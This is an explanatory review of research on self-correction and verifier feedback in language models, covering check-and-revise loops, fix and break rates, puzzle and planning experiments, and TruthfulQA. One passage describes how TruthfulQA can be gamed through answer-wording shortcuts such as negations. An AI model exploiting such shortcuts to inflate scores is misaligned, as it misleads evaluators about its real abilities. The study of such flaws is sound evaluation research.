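# Whether Verifier Feedback Makes Language Models More Truthful and Better at Following Constraints

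## Truthfulness, constraints and the ways of checking an answer

Language models sometimes make false statements or ignore part of what the user asked for. A common remedy is to check the answer and give the result to the model for a second attempt. The check can come from the model itself, another model, or a tool or reference text, such as a word-counting program or an encyclopedia entry. Researchers have tried this on tasks including arithmetic, computer code and factual questions. Performance improved greatly in some cases and got worse in others.

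*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample question that asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The reply must give a name, a location and a year in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. If a model instead wrote 520 words and dated the rink to 1896, its answer would contain a false fact and break the word limit.

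An answer that gives a wrong date and exceeds its word limit can be checked in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to check its answer. It may correct the date, shorten the text, do both, or reply that nothing is wrong. A more thorough check is to give the same model the question and answer in a new conversation and ask it to go through every factual claim and requirement one at a time. A different model can also do this, and may have the right date where the first did not. An encyclopedia entry can be used to check the date and a three-line program can count the words, but neither can check both.

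### Truth, honesty and constraints

The wrong date is a failure of truthfulness, but not necessarily of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A model that has picked up the date 1896 and repeats it is honest but wrong. A model that gives 1876 when asked neutrally, but 1896 to a user who seems to want 1896, is also dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model as believing, roughly, what it answers consistently across related questions. Checking an encyclopedia can show that the date is wrong, but not whether the model believed the right one.

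*TruthfulQA* (2021), a question set built around common misconceptions, counts "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that declines every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness. When revising, a model can respond to criticism of a wrong date by deleting it, which makes the answer more truthful but less informative. An experiment that reports only one of the two scores will miss either the gain or the loss.

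The 520 words are a failure of constraint adherence, which means meeting *every* stated requirement, such as a word limit or a ban on a particular step. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. When they tested GPT-4 in 2023, it followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but satisfied all the instructions in only 76.9% of the prompts.

Pressure is anything in the prompt or the task that rewards a false answer or a broken constraint. Examples include a user who insists on a wrong answer, such as 1896, and a request for more detail than fits within a 487-word limit.

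### Who or what does the checking

The generator is the model that writes the answer. In weak self-review, the generator checks its answer in the same conversation, after a general request to do so. In strong self-review, it checks the answer in a structured way, for example item by item or in a fresh conversation.

There is some reason to expect that a fresh conversation helps a model correct its errors. In an illustration from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the wrong answer "3" is planted for 1 + 1. The model corrects it when it appears in the user's message but ends its reply without correcting it when it appears in the model's own turn, so ignorance of arithmetic can't explain the failure. But a fresh conversation usually changes more than one thing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a same-session reviewer, which could see the original request, with a fresh-session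 reviewer, which saw only the finished text. A difference between them could come from the fresh session or from the missing request.

"Weak" and "strong" are working labels that papers define differently. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, use "weak" for automatic checks that take few resources and "strong" for inspection by users, which would make both kinds of self-review weak. Running code appears in both of their categories. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, instead classify feedback by its source, calling it "intrinsic" if the model has only its own resources and external if it can draw on a tool, a document or a person. They also note that the field uses "self-correction" loosely. It can mean a model rereading its own answer or a model reading the output of a code interpreter.

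An external verifier is any checker outside the generator. A language model that gives the verdict is a model judge, whether or not it is also the generator. A second model may improve the answers simply because it is better at the task. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had one small open model, Qwen3-8B, review and rewrite the maths answers of another, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B answering alone scored 6.4 points higher still. Most of the apparent benefit of checking therefore came from using a stronger model.

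An exact verifier is an external verifier whose verdicts are correct by construction. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, call this a "sound verifier" and use several. One checks whether an arithmetic expression equals 24. Another rejects a graph colouring if any two points joined by a line have the same colour. A third checks whether each action in a plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches its goal.

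Checks done by a program can still be wrong. A program that matches text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has complied, but a simple text match fails it. Their looser scoring rule strips out such formatting and can also ignore the first line of a reply, but it passes some answers that really are too long. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies of verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model doing the same job passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Model judges tend to err towards acceptance, and some will even approve a response consisting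 of a single colon. One exception is a scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### The check-and-revise loop

A check becomes feedback when its result goes back to the generator. The generator writes a draft, a verifier judges it, and the generator receives a report of the verdict and writes a revision. A stopping rule determines whether the cycle repeats.

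A model may correct some of its own errors while writing a draft. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models begin a solution, altered something in the working (a decimal point, say, or a plus sign), and let the models continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89.3%, compared with 96.4% without the alteration. The smaller Nemo 12B fell from 87.7% to 9.3%. A draft from a model like R1 therefore reaches the reviewer with many slips already corrected.

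A verifier can report only that the previous answer was wrong, identify the first error, or list all the errors. Some systems skip this report and ask directly for a better answer, so the verdict and revision happen in one step and the verdict can't be observed separately. A second attempt might also succeed just because it is another try. Careful experiments therefore include blind retries (new attempts from the original prompt, with no mention of the failed one) and placebo feedback (a report in the usual form that carries no information about the error).

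Stechly and colleagues end the loop when the verifier accepts an answer or after 15 rounds. Some experiments stop on an oracle label, meaning that the experimenter uses the known correct answer to decide whether the model should try again. This works for measuring how much perfect checking would help, but Kamoi and colleagues class it as unrealistic because a user who had the correct answer would not need the model.

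### Noticing, repairing and leaving alone

This loop can fail in three ways. The verifier can miss an error, the generator can fail to repair an error that the verifier caught, and the process can introduce an error into a correct answer.

Kamoi and colleagues find that the main difficulty in self-correction is usually noticing the error. Models revise well when given reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce it for their own work. How well they notice an error depends heavily on what kind it is. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) suggests that a model may notice its own shaky reasoning and still miss a fluent answer that is false. Our date of 1896 is an error of the second kind, since nothing in the wording reveals it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) further separates detecting that a solution is wrong from locating the first wrong step.

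Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps little if the model doesn't know the right one. A model that never learned the rink's date can only guess again when told that 1896 is wrong. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem with obscure chemical compounds. Without a reference value in the report, the repair rate falls to nearly zero, so better detection does not improve accuracy.

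Models often struggle to leave right answers alone when asked to review them, partly because the request suggests a mistake whether or not there is one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models five different review instructions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, keeping the first answers fixed. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, and fell least with the neutral wording. When the wording pushed harder for a change, the additional right answers that models made wrong outnumbered the additional wrong answers they corrected.

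### The net gain

These failures combine into a short formula. Let $p$ be the baseline accuracy, the share of drafts that are right. The verifier flags a share $d$ of the wrong drafts (the detection rate), and the generator repairs a share $r$ of those (the repair rate). The verifier also flags a share $a$ of the right drafts (the false-alarm rate), and revision spoils a share $h$ of those (the harm rate). Drafts that nobody flags stay as they are. Review therefore adds $(1-p)dr$ to accuracy and takes away $pah$:

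$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,d\,r - p\,a\,h$$

The fix rate, $dr$, is the share of wrong answers that review makes right, and the break rate, $ah$, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a system revises every answer, $d$ and $a$ are both 1 and only these two overall rates can be observed, as is usual in published experiments.

Take a reviewer with $d=0.5$, $r=0.6$, $a=0.1$ and $h=0.5$, and give it 1,000 questions.

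| | 60% right at first | 90% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts flagged and repaired | 120 | 30 |
| Right drafts | 600 | 900 |
| Right drafts flagged and spoiled | 30 | 45 |
| Change in accuracy | +9 points | −1.5 points |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but in the second it has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. Review breaks even when $p/(1-p)$ equals $dr/ah$, which is 0.30/0.05, or 6, so $p$ is about 0.857. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition as a multiplier. The fix rate must be 3 times the break rate to break even when baseline accuracy is 75%, and 19 times when it is 95%.

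Zhang reports that revising answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on BoolQ by 1.1 points. Out of 1,319 answers, the 8B model corrected 381 that were wrong and spoiled 44 that were right. Out of 3,270, the 70B model corrected 122 and spoiled 159. Both models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, and the 70B model spoiled a smaller share of its right ones, 5.4% against 19.1%. It still lost accuracy because it started at 89.3%, which left few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil, while the 8B model started at 17.4%.

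That 17.4% is somewhat suspect, however, because models of about the same size score near 88% on GSM8K in the runs by Silver and colleagues. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026), which uses the same formula, warns that answers marked wrong in these experiments are often ones the grading program could not read. If a draft runs out of room before it states a final answer, the program marks it wrong, and a revision that merely states the answer looks like a repair. In a small set of tests on two very large models, revision seemed to add as much as 27.5 points, but the net change was exactly zero on questions where the program could read both the draft's answer and the revision's. Some of the 381 repairs may be of this kind.

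The formula also fits a case with a reference source. In *Grounded verification*, 22% of a model's claims about molecular formulas were wrong at first. The checker caught 82% of these errors, and the model corrected 97% of the caught errors once it had the reference value. That should leave 4.5% of the claims wrong, and the measured rate was 4%.

An exact verifier never flags a right answer, so $a$ is zero and the second term disappears. As long as the loop stops when the verifier accepts, review can't lower accuracy. An exact verifier also catches every wrong answer, so at a 90% baseline the reviewer in the table would gain 6 points instead of losing 1.5. At that baseline, even small verifier errors can shrink this gain or turn it into a loss. With the same repair and harm rates, the MATH-500 rule checker, which wrongly rejects 10.4% of right answers, would gain 1.3 points, and the model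 judge would lose 3.3.

The guarantee covers only the property that the verifier checks. A word counter makes $a$ zero for length, but a model that shortens an overlong answer can still replace a correct date with a wrong one.

### Comparing on the same questions

Total scores alone don't show how many answers a model fixed and how many it broke. Reitich reworks a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. It could have fixed none and broken 8, or fixed all 9 of its errors and broken 17. When an oracle label prevented it from revising right answers, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195, so it must have fixed four and broken none.

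Experimenters therefore compare conditions on the same items, so that no condition can look better because it had easier questions. McNemar's test uses only the items that are right under one condition and wrong under the other, since the rest favour neither. It tests whether these changes favour one condition more often than would be expected by chance.

By that test, Llama-3.1-70B's 159 broken and 122 repaired answers are fairly convincing evidence of a loss, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Zhang also reports a run in which another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, repaired 27 GSM8K answers and broke 31, a split that chance alone would often produce.

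## Self-correction compared with an outside checker on maths, puzzles and plans

In early 2023, Kim and colleagues reported that RCI, a method in which a model criticises its answer and then improves it, added about 7 points on GSM8K and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains depended on the answer key.

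### Reviewing with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets (1,319 and 1,221 questions) and GPT-4 on a random 200 questions from each. They used three prompts in one conversation. The first asked the question, the second told the model, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the third asked it to improve the answer using the problems it had found. They ran this weak form of self-review for up to two rounds. They also tested the models on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, and made them answer from memory.

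| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

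In the last column the key serves as an oracle label, so the model never gets a chance to spoil a right answer, and every request for a review means that the current answer is wrong. (GPT-4's GSM8K row is the result that Reitich reworked into fixed and broken answers.)

On a multiple-choice test, that second piece of information can raise the score a lot by itself. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong at first. If it had then picked a new option at random each time, it would have found the right one among the remaining four within two tries half the time, raising its score to 87.9%. Its actual score was 89.7%, so almost all of the gain could have come from eliminating wrong options. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, less than the 91% it would have reached by guessing in the same way.

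When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers without the answer key, its score on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords in matches and switched to "competition". The wrong options in this dataset are usually somewhat relevant to the question, so a model told to find problems can find a reason to switch to one of them.

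GPT-3.5 also spoiled right answers in arithmetic when it reviewed its own work. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. The model first calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in total, which is right. On review, it calculated that four yogurts last two days, halved the number of days to 15, and changed its answer to $37.50. It kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions, but its changes were more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

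Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, a 70B open model. One was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds of this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop is a net loss of one question out of 200, which is no evidence of harm. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to 43.0% on CommonSenseQA. Neither model improved, which fits the paper's title, but only Llama-2 clearly got worse with this wording.

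### Requirements that appear only in the review

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the evidence for Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own text. One of its tests gives the model 20 to 30 words and scores how many it uses in a passage. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly say that the model had to use *all* of them. In one example, the model received 30 words and used 16. The review prompt then had the model list the missing words and add them.

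Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised coverage of the required words from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues reran it with GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1% using seven model calls. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that includes "ALL" of the words. Coverage was 81.8% after a single call, and applying Self-Refine to these drafts lowered it to 75.1%.

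This artefact matters most for constraint adherence. If a user mentions a word limit only when asking for a revision, the revision will do better on length, but the first draft would have done better too if the original prompt had included the limit.

### Debate compared with a vote

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared it with self-consistency, which takes several independent answers and keeps the most common one.

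| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate helps. But voting gained more from the same number of answers, and the second round of debate added nothing. Most of the benefit seems to come from having several answers to choose from. Ordinary self-review takes three calls for one round and five for two, so it also has to be compared with the same number of fresh attempts, and do better.

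### Exact verifiers on puzzles and plans

For some problems, a program can check a proposed answer without knowing any solution in advance, and an experiment that uses such a program to decide when to stop describes something a user could really do. Stechly and colleagues, whose exact verifiers appeared above, presented their comparison at the ICLR conference in 2025. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains:

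- Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, where joined points must differ in colour and the number of colours is limited.
- Blocksworld, where the model plans how to restack blocks. It is a STRIPS planning problem, meaning that each action has stated preconditions and effects.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with the actions and properties renamed so that common sense is no help.

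In the self-critique arm, GPT-4 received its own answer in a separate prompt, judged it and explained what was wrong. The critique then went back to GPT-4 along with all earlier attempts. In the other arm, a program judged the answers. Both arms ran for up to 15 rounds.

| Problems solved (%) | One answer | Self-critique | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | 15 blind retries | 25 blind retries |
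|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld, and checking by the program produced higher scores than self-critique on every task. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on a separate set of right and wrong answers.

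| GPT-4 as judge | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | Right answers rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly all of them. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, but 76.4% of the colourings were wrong, so rejecting every colouring would have been more accurate. GPT-4 discarded most of its valid colourings and kept revising until it ran out of rounds.

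In Game of 24, the problem was instead that GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong answers, and the loop makes up to 15 checks. If the mistakes are independent, a run of 15 wrong answers has about an 81% chance of containing one that GPT-4 accepts. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step before giving its verdict, it accepted only 0.2% of wrong answers, and the loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the program's 38%. The verdicts took 17 times as many output tokens. The same change did not help in graph colouring, where the score went from 2% to 0%, or in Blocksworld, where it went from 55% to 53%.

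### One graph, two checkers

One of the graphs has 14 points, numbered 0 to 13, and 17 lines between them. Three colours are enough to colour it so that no line joins two points of the same colour. GPT-4's first colouring gave points 9, 10, 11 and 13 the same colour, which breaks that rule on three lines: 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13.

GPT-4's critique found 9–11, missed the other two conflicts, and added one between points 0 and 3, which no line joins. The second colouring was much better. Its only conflict was 3–11, and giving point 3 the first colour would have solved the puzzle. The critique missed that conflict and named three others (2–3, 7–11 and 9–13), all between points that no line joins. In response, GPT-4 changed most of the colouring and ended up with two conflicts, 0–9 and 1–13. After 15 critiques, none of its 16 colourings was valid. Every critique correctly judged the colouring to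 be incorrect, but most of the reasons it gave were wrong.

A program compares the colours at the two ends of each of the 17 lines. For the first colouring, it reports all three conflicts, only the 9–11 conflict, or only that the colouring is wrong, depending on how much the experimenters want to pass on. For the second, it would have reported only the 3–11 conflict.

The fuller report didn't help much across the 100 graphs. GPT-4 solved 38% when told only that its last colouring was wrong and 34% when given the complete list of conflicts. With 100 problems per condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Stechly and colleagues then removed the history as well, so GPT-4 retried without seeing its earlier answers or any feedback, and the program picked out any valid answer. This solved 40% of the graphs in 15 tries and cost less to run, because the prompt didn't grow with each round.

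They conclude that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. This is true for graph colouring and mostly true for Game of 24, where 15 blind retries achieved 23 of the 33 points gained with the fullest feedback. Mystery Blocksworld scores are too low to show much. The conclusion fits Blocksworld less well. Naming the first faulty step raised the score there from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would explain, while 25 blind retries reached only 72%. So correct criticism can help in a domain where the model already has some competence.

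Without a verifier, however, extra guesses barely helped. Taking the most common of 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% in the four domains, about the same as a single answer. Voting had worked on GSM8K because each question has one right answer, which GPT-3.5 usually found. It didn't help with graph colouring because a graph has many valid colourings and GPT-4 usually found none of them.

GPT-4 was also far worse at explaining what was wrong with a plan than at judging whether the plan was valid. Of 40 Blocksworld plans it had written that contained an impossible step, it recognised 25 as wrong, but it never correctly named the first impossible step and the condition that failed.

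### Better instructions and a wider benchmark

Later work on planning got much better results from self-critique. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Self-critique raised its score from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier, while feedback from a program gave 91.5%. The critique prompt contained the formal rules and told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict.

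The gain from self-review in this case depended on how strong the review was. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another on a harder set of 1,000 problems, where the first plan was right about 56% of the time. With the formal rules, the numbered procedure and a single judgement per plan, the loop reached 79.5%. Accuracy fell to 74.4% without the rules, and to 64.0% without the procedure as well. Without the instruction to verify each action, it was 57.5%, hardly better than with no review.

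It doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because GPT-4 gained nothing in Blocksworld from reasoning step by step. Gemini's planning prompt also included 16 worked plans, and for the 89.3% result it was given eight examples of correct critiques, whose verdicts the experimenters had checked with a program. Bohnet and colleagues didn't test having Gemini retry without seeing its critiques until it accepted a plan, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped or only the decision to accept or reject.

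*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a broader benchmark, *CorrectBench*, which applies 11 correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averages the results over several models. Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The results are less encouraging for plain review. RCI, the method behind the 2023 claims, lowered scores on four of the seven datasets, with changes ranging from −5.3 to +5.9 points. Reflexion, which has the model reflect on failed attempts, lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six datasets when it had no outside tools, but gained on all six when it had them.

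Self-Refine raised scores on all six of its datasets, by between 1 and 22 points. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy went from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is oddly low, because GPQA normally offers four options and random guessing would score 25%. If the models were below chance, the grader probably couldn't read many of their first answers, the problem Chen, Qu and Wang warned about.

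In *CorrectBench*, Tie and colleagues also report fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers checking questions about its draft. On HotpotQA this fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and broke 6.7% of the right ones, which is far better than anything Huang and colleagues saw. But Claude was already right on 88.3% of the questions, so the net-gain formula gives an improvement of about 0.2 points.

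False alarms remain common in language models newer than GPT-4. *CP-SynC* (2026) studies how to turn word problems into formal constraint models that a solver can run. When asked to criticise reference constraint models known to be valid, GPT-4o wrongly found a flaw in 36.0% of them and DeepSeek-V3 in 28.3%. Checking programs written by the language models did somewhat better but still rejected 24.3% and 22.7% of valid reference solutions, respectively.

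### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often check their own steps. The earlier negative result no longer holds as a general rule for these models. Asking them to review their answers now helps on problems whose answers are easy to check, and it rarely makes their answers worse in the way it did for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The strongest models gain little from it on maths and expert questions.

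The clearest evidence for the change comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). It tested five recent models, not all of them reasoning models, on SAT problems, which require setting each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. As with graph colouring, a solution is hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their own answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

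Stav and colleagues had no blind-retry condition, but their break rates provide some of the missing evidence. Haiku never changed a right answer to a wrong one. It fails a quarter of the time, so if it had started each problem afresh, it would have lost many of its right answers. It must therefore have recognised at least most of its valid solutions. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its valid colourings.

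Revising answers brought little or no net gain on questions where checking an answer takes as much knowledge as finding it. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, about what one would expect if it had simply answered again. Haiku lost slightly more than it gained on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Across the BBEH tasks, average gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although the verifiability ratings came from other language models.

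Zhang tested 29 open models, some of them trained to reason, and found that reviewing their answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Some of the better results came from reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 130 wrong GSM8K answers and made 44 right ones wrong, a gain of 6.5 points. Such a gain may partly reflect extra time to reason. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another reasoning model, hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing 650 of its 1,319 first attempts on GSM8K. It corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform with enough tokens to finish.

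The strongest reasoning models gain so little partly because they have already done most of their correcting by the time they state a result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model arrived at a possible answer. Over 90% of the reflection after the first such answer confirmed it. This reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

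Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the training data raised final accuracy by about 4 points, with 3.75 coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on self-checking therefore seems to improve a model's problem-solving much more than its ability to correct wrong answers. Some developers now train models directly to check answers. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, also from NeurIPS 2025, combines answering and judging one's own answers in one reinforcement-learning process.

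A model's visible reasoning doesn't reliably show where it corrected an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted errors in the working of GSM8K solutions. DeepSeek-R1 family models reached the right final answer without correcting the planted error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Counting phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" would miss most of these recoveries.

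The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 got 168 of 500 harder GSM8K-style problems wrong and recognised 137 of those solutions as wrong when asked. A DeepSeek model got only 30 wrong and recognised 17. These figures cover only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored perfectly, and GPT-3.5 may simply have been more inclined to call solutions wrong. Even so, a review that relied on the DeepSeek model's verdict would have left 13 of its 30 wrong solutions unchanged.

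## Self-review on questions that invite false answers

A model can check a maths solution by redoing the calculation. Common misconceptions are harder to catch, because a model that has learned one in training will probably rely on it again when it checks its answer. The main experiments on whether self-review helps with misconceptions use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on them.

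### How TruthfulQA is built and scored

One TruthfulQA question is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3 answered that coughing can help, but "cough CPR" does not work. *TruthfulQA* calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because similar statements are common in its training text. Larger models learn that text better, and in 2021 this made them worse at the test. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions and the largest to 20.4%. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

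The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Each question has several true and false reference answers and a source.

In the original test, models answer in their own words and people judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative. For the best GPT-3 set-up, 58% of answers were true and 21% were both true and informative. UnifiedQA, a model with only 60 million parameters, matched GPT-3's 58% for truth, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative, so truthfulness scores alone would not show the difference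 between the two models.

Human judging is expensive, so many experiments use automatic scores that compare an answer with true and false reference answers. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and BLEURT uses a trained model to estimate similarity of meaning. An answer scores well if it is closer to the nearest true reference than to the nearest false one. BLEURT matched the human verdict on 91% of the largest GPT-3's answers but on only 72% of the human participant's. Labelling all of the participant's answers true would have been right 94% of the time. These scores therefore depend partly on wording, and can be wrong about good answers that are phrased differently from the references.

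### Shortcuts, age and training data

The original multiple-choice version had a different weakness, because it offered one true answer among several false ones, many of which paraphrased each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and Evans et al. took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the flaw. This is fairly weak evidence, since guessing also scores higher with two options.

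The new version has shortcuts too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length, hedging and negation. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations, but only to 68.0% without the measure of hedging. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This pattern is natural in a test of misconceptions, but it means a model can gain points just by preferring answers that deny something.

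TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so recent models have probably seen many of them in training. Evans and colleagues also say that developers may have used the test, or questions like it, as a target when training models to act as assistants. It is unclear how much this inflates scores, but the test no longer separates models well. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, ran a multiple-choice version on eleven models. Eight of them, including the small Mistral 7B and the much stronger Claude 5 Sonnet, scored between 89.0% and 89.2%.

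### A gain on TruthfulQA and a loss on HotpotQA

*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) reports an early result in favour of self-review. The study tested GPT-3.5 with no external feedback. The model answered each question four times independently, criticised each answer, and then answered once more, given all the answers and critiques. The researchers avoided repeated rounds of review because asking the model to try again hints that its last answer was wrong.

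Seeing several answers might help even without critiques. To test this, Li and colleagues ran an "exploration-only" control in which the model saw its earlier answers but no critiques.

| GPT-3.5 | Single answer | Earlier answers only | Earlier answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, BLEURT | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 50.5 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
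| HotpotQA, checked by hand (%) | 80.3 | 80.8 | 76.2 |

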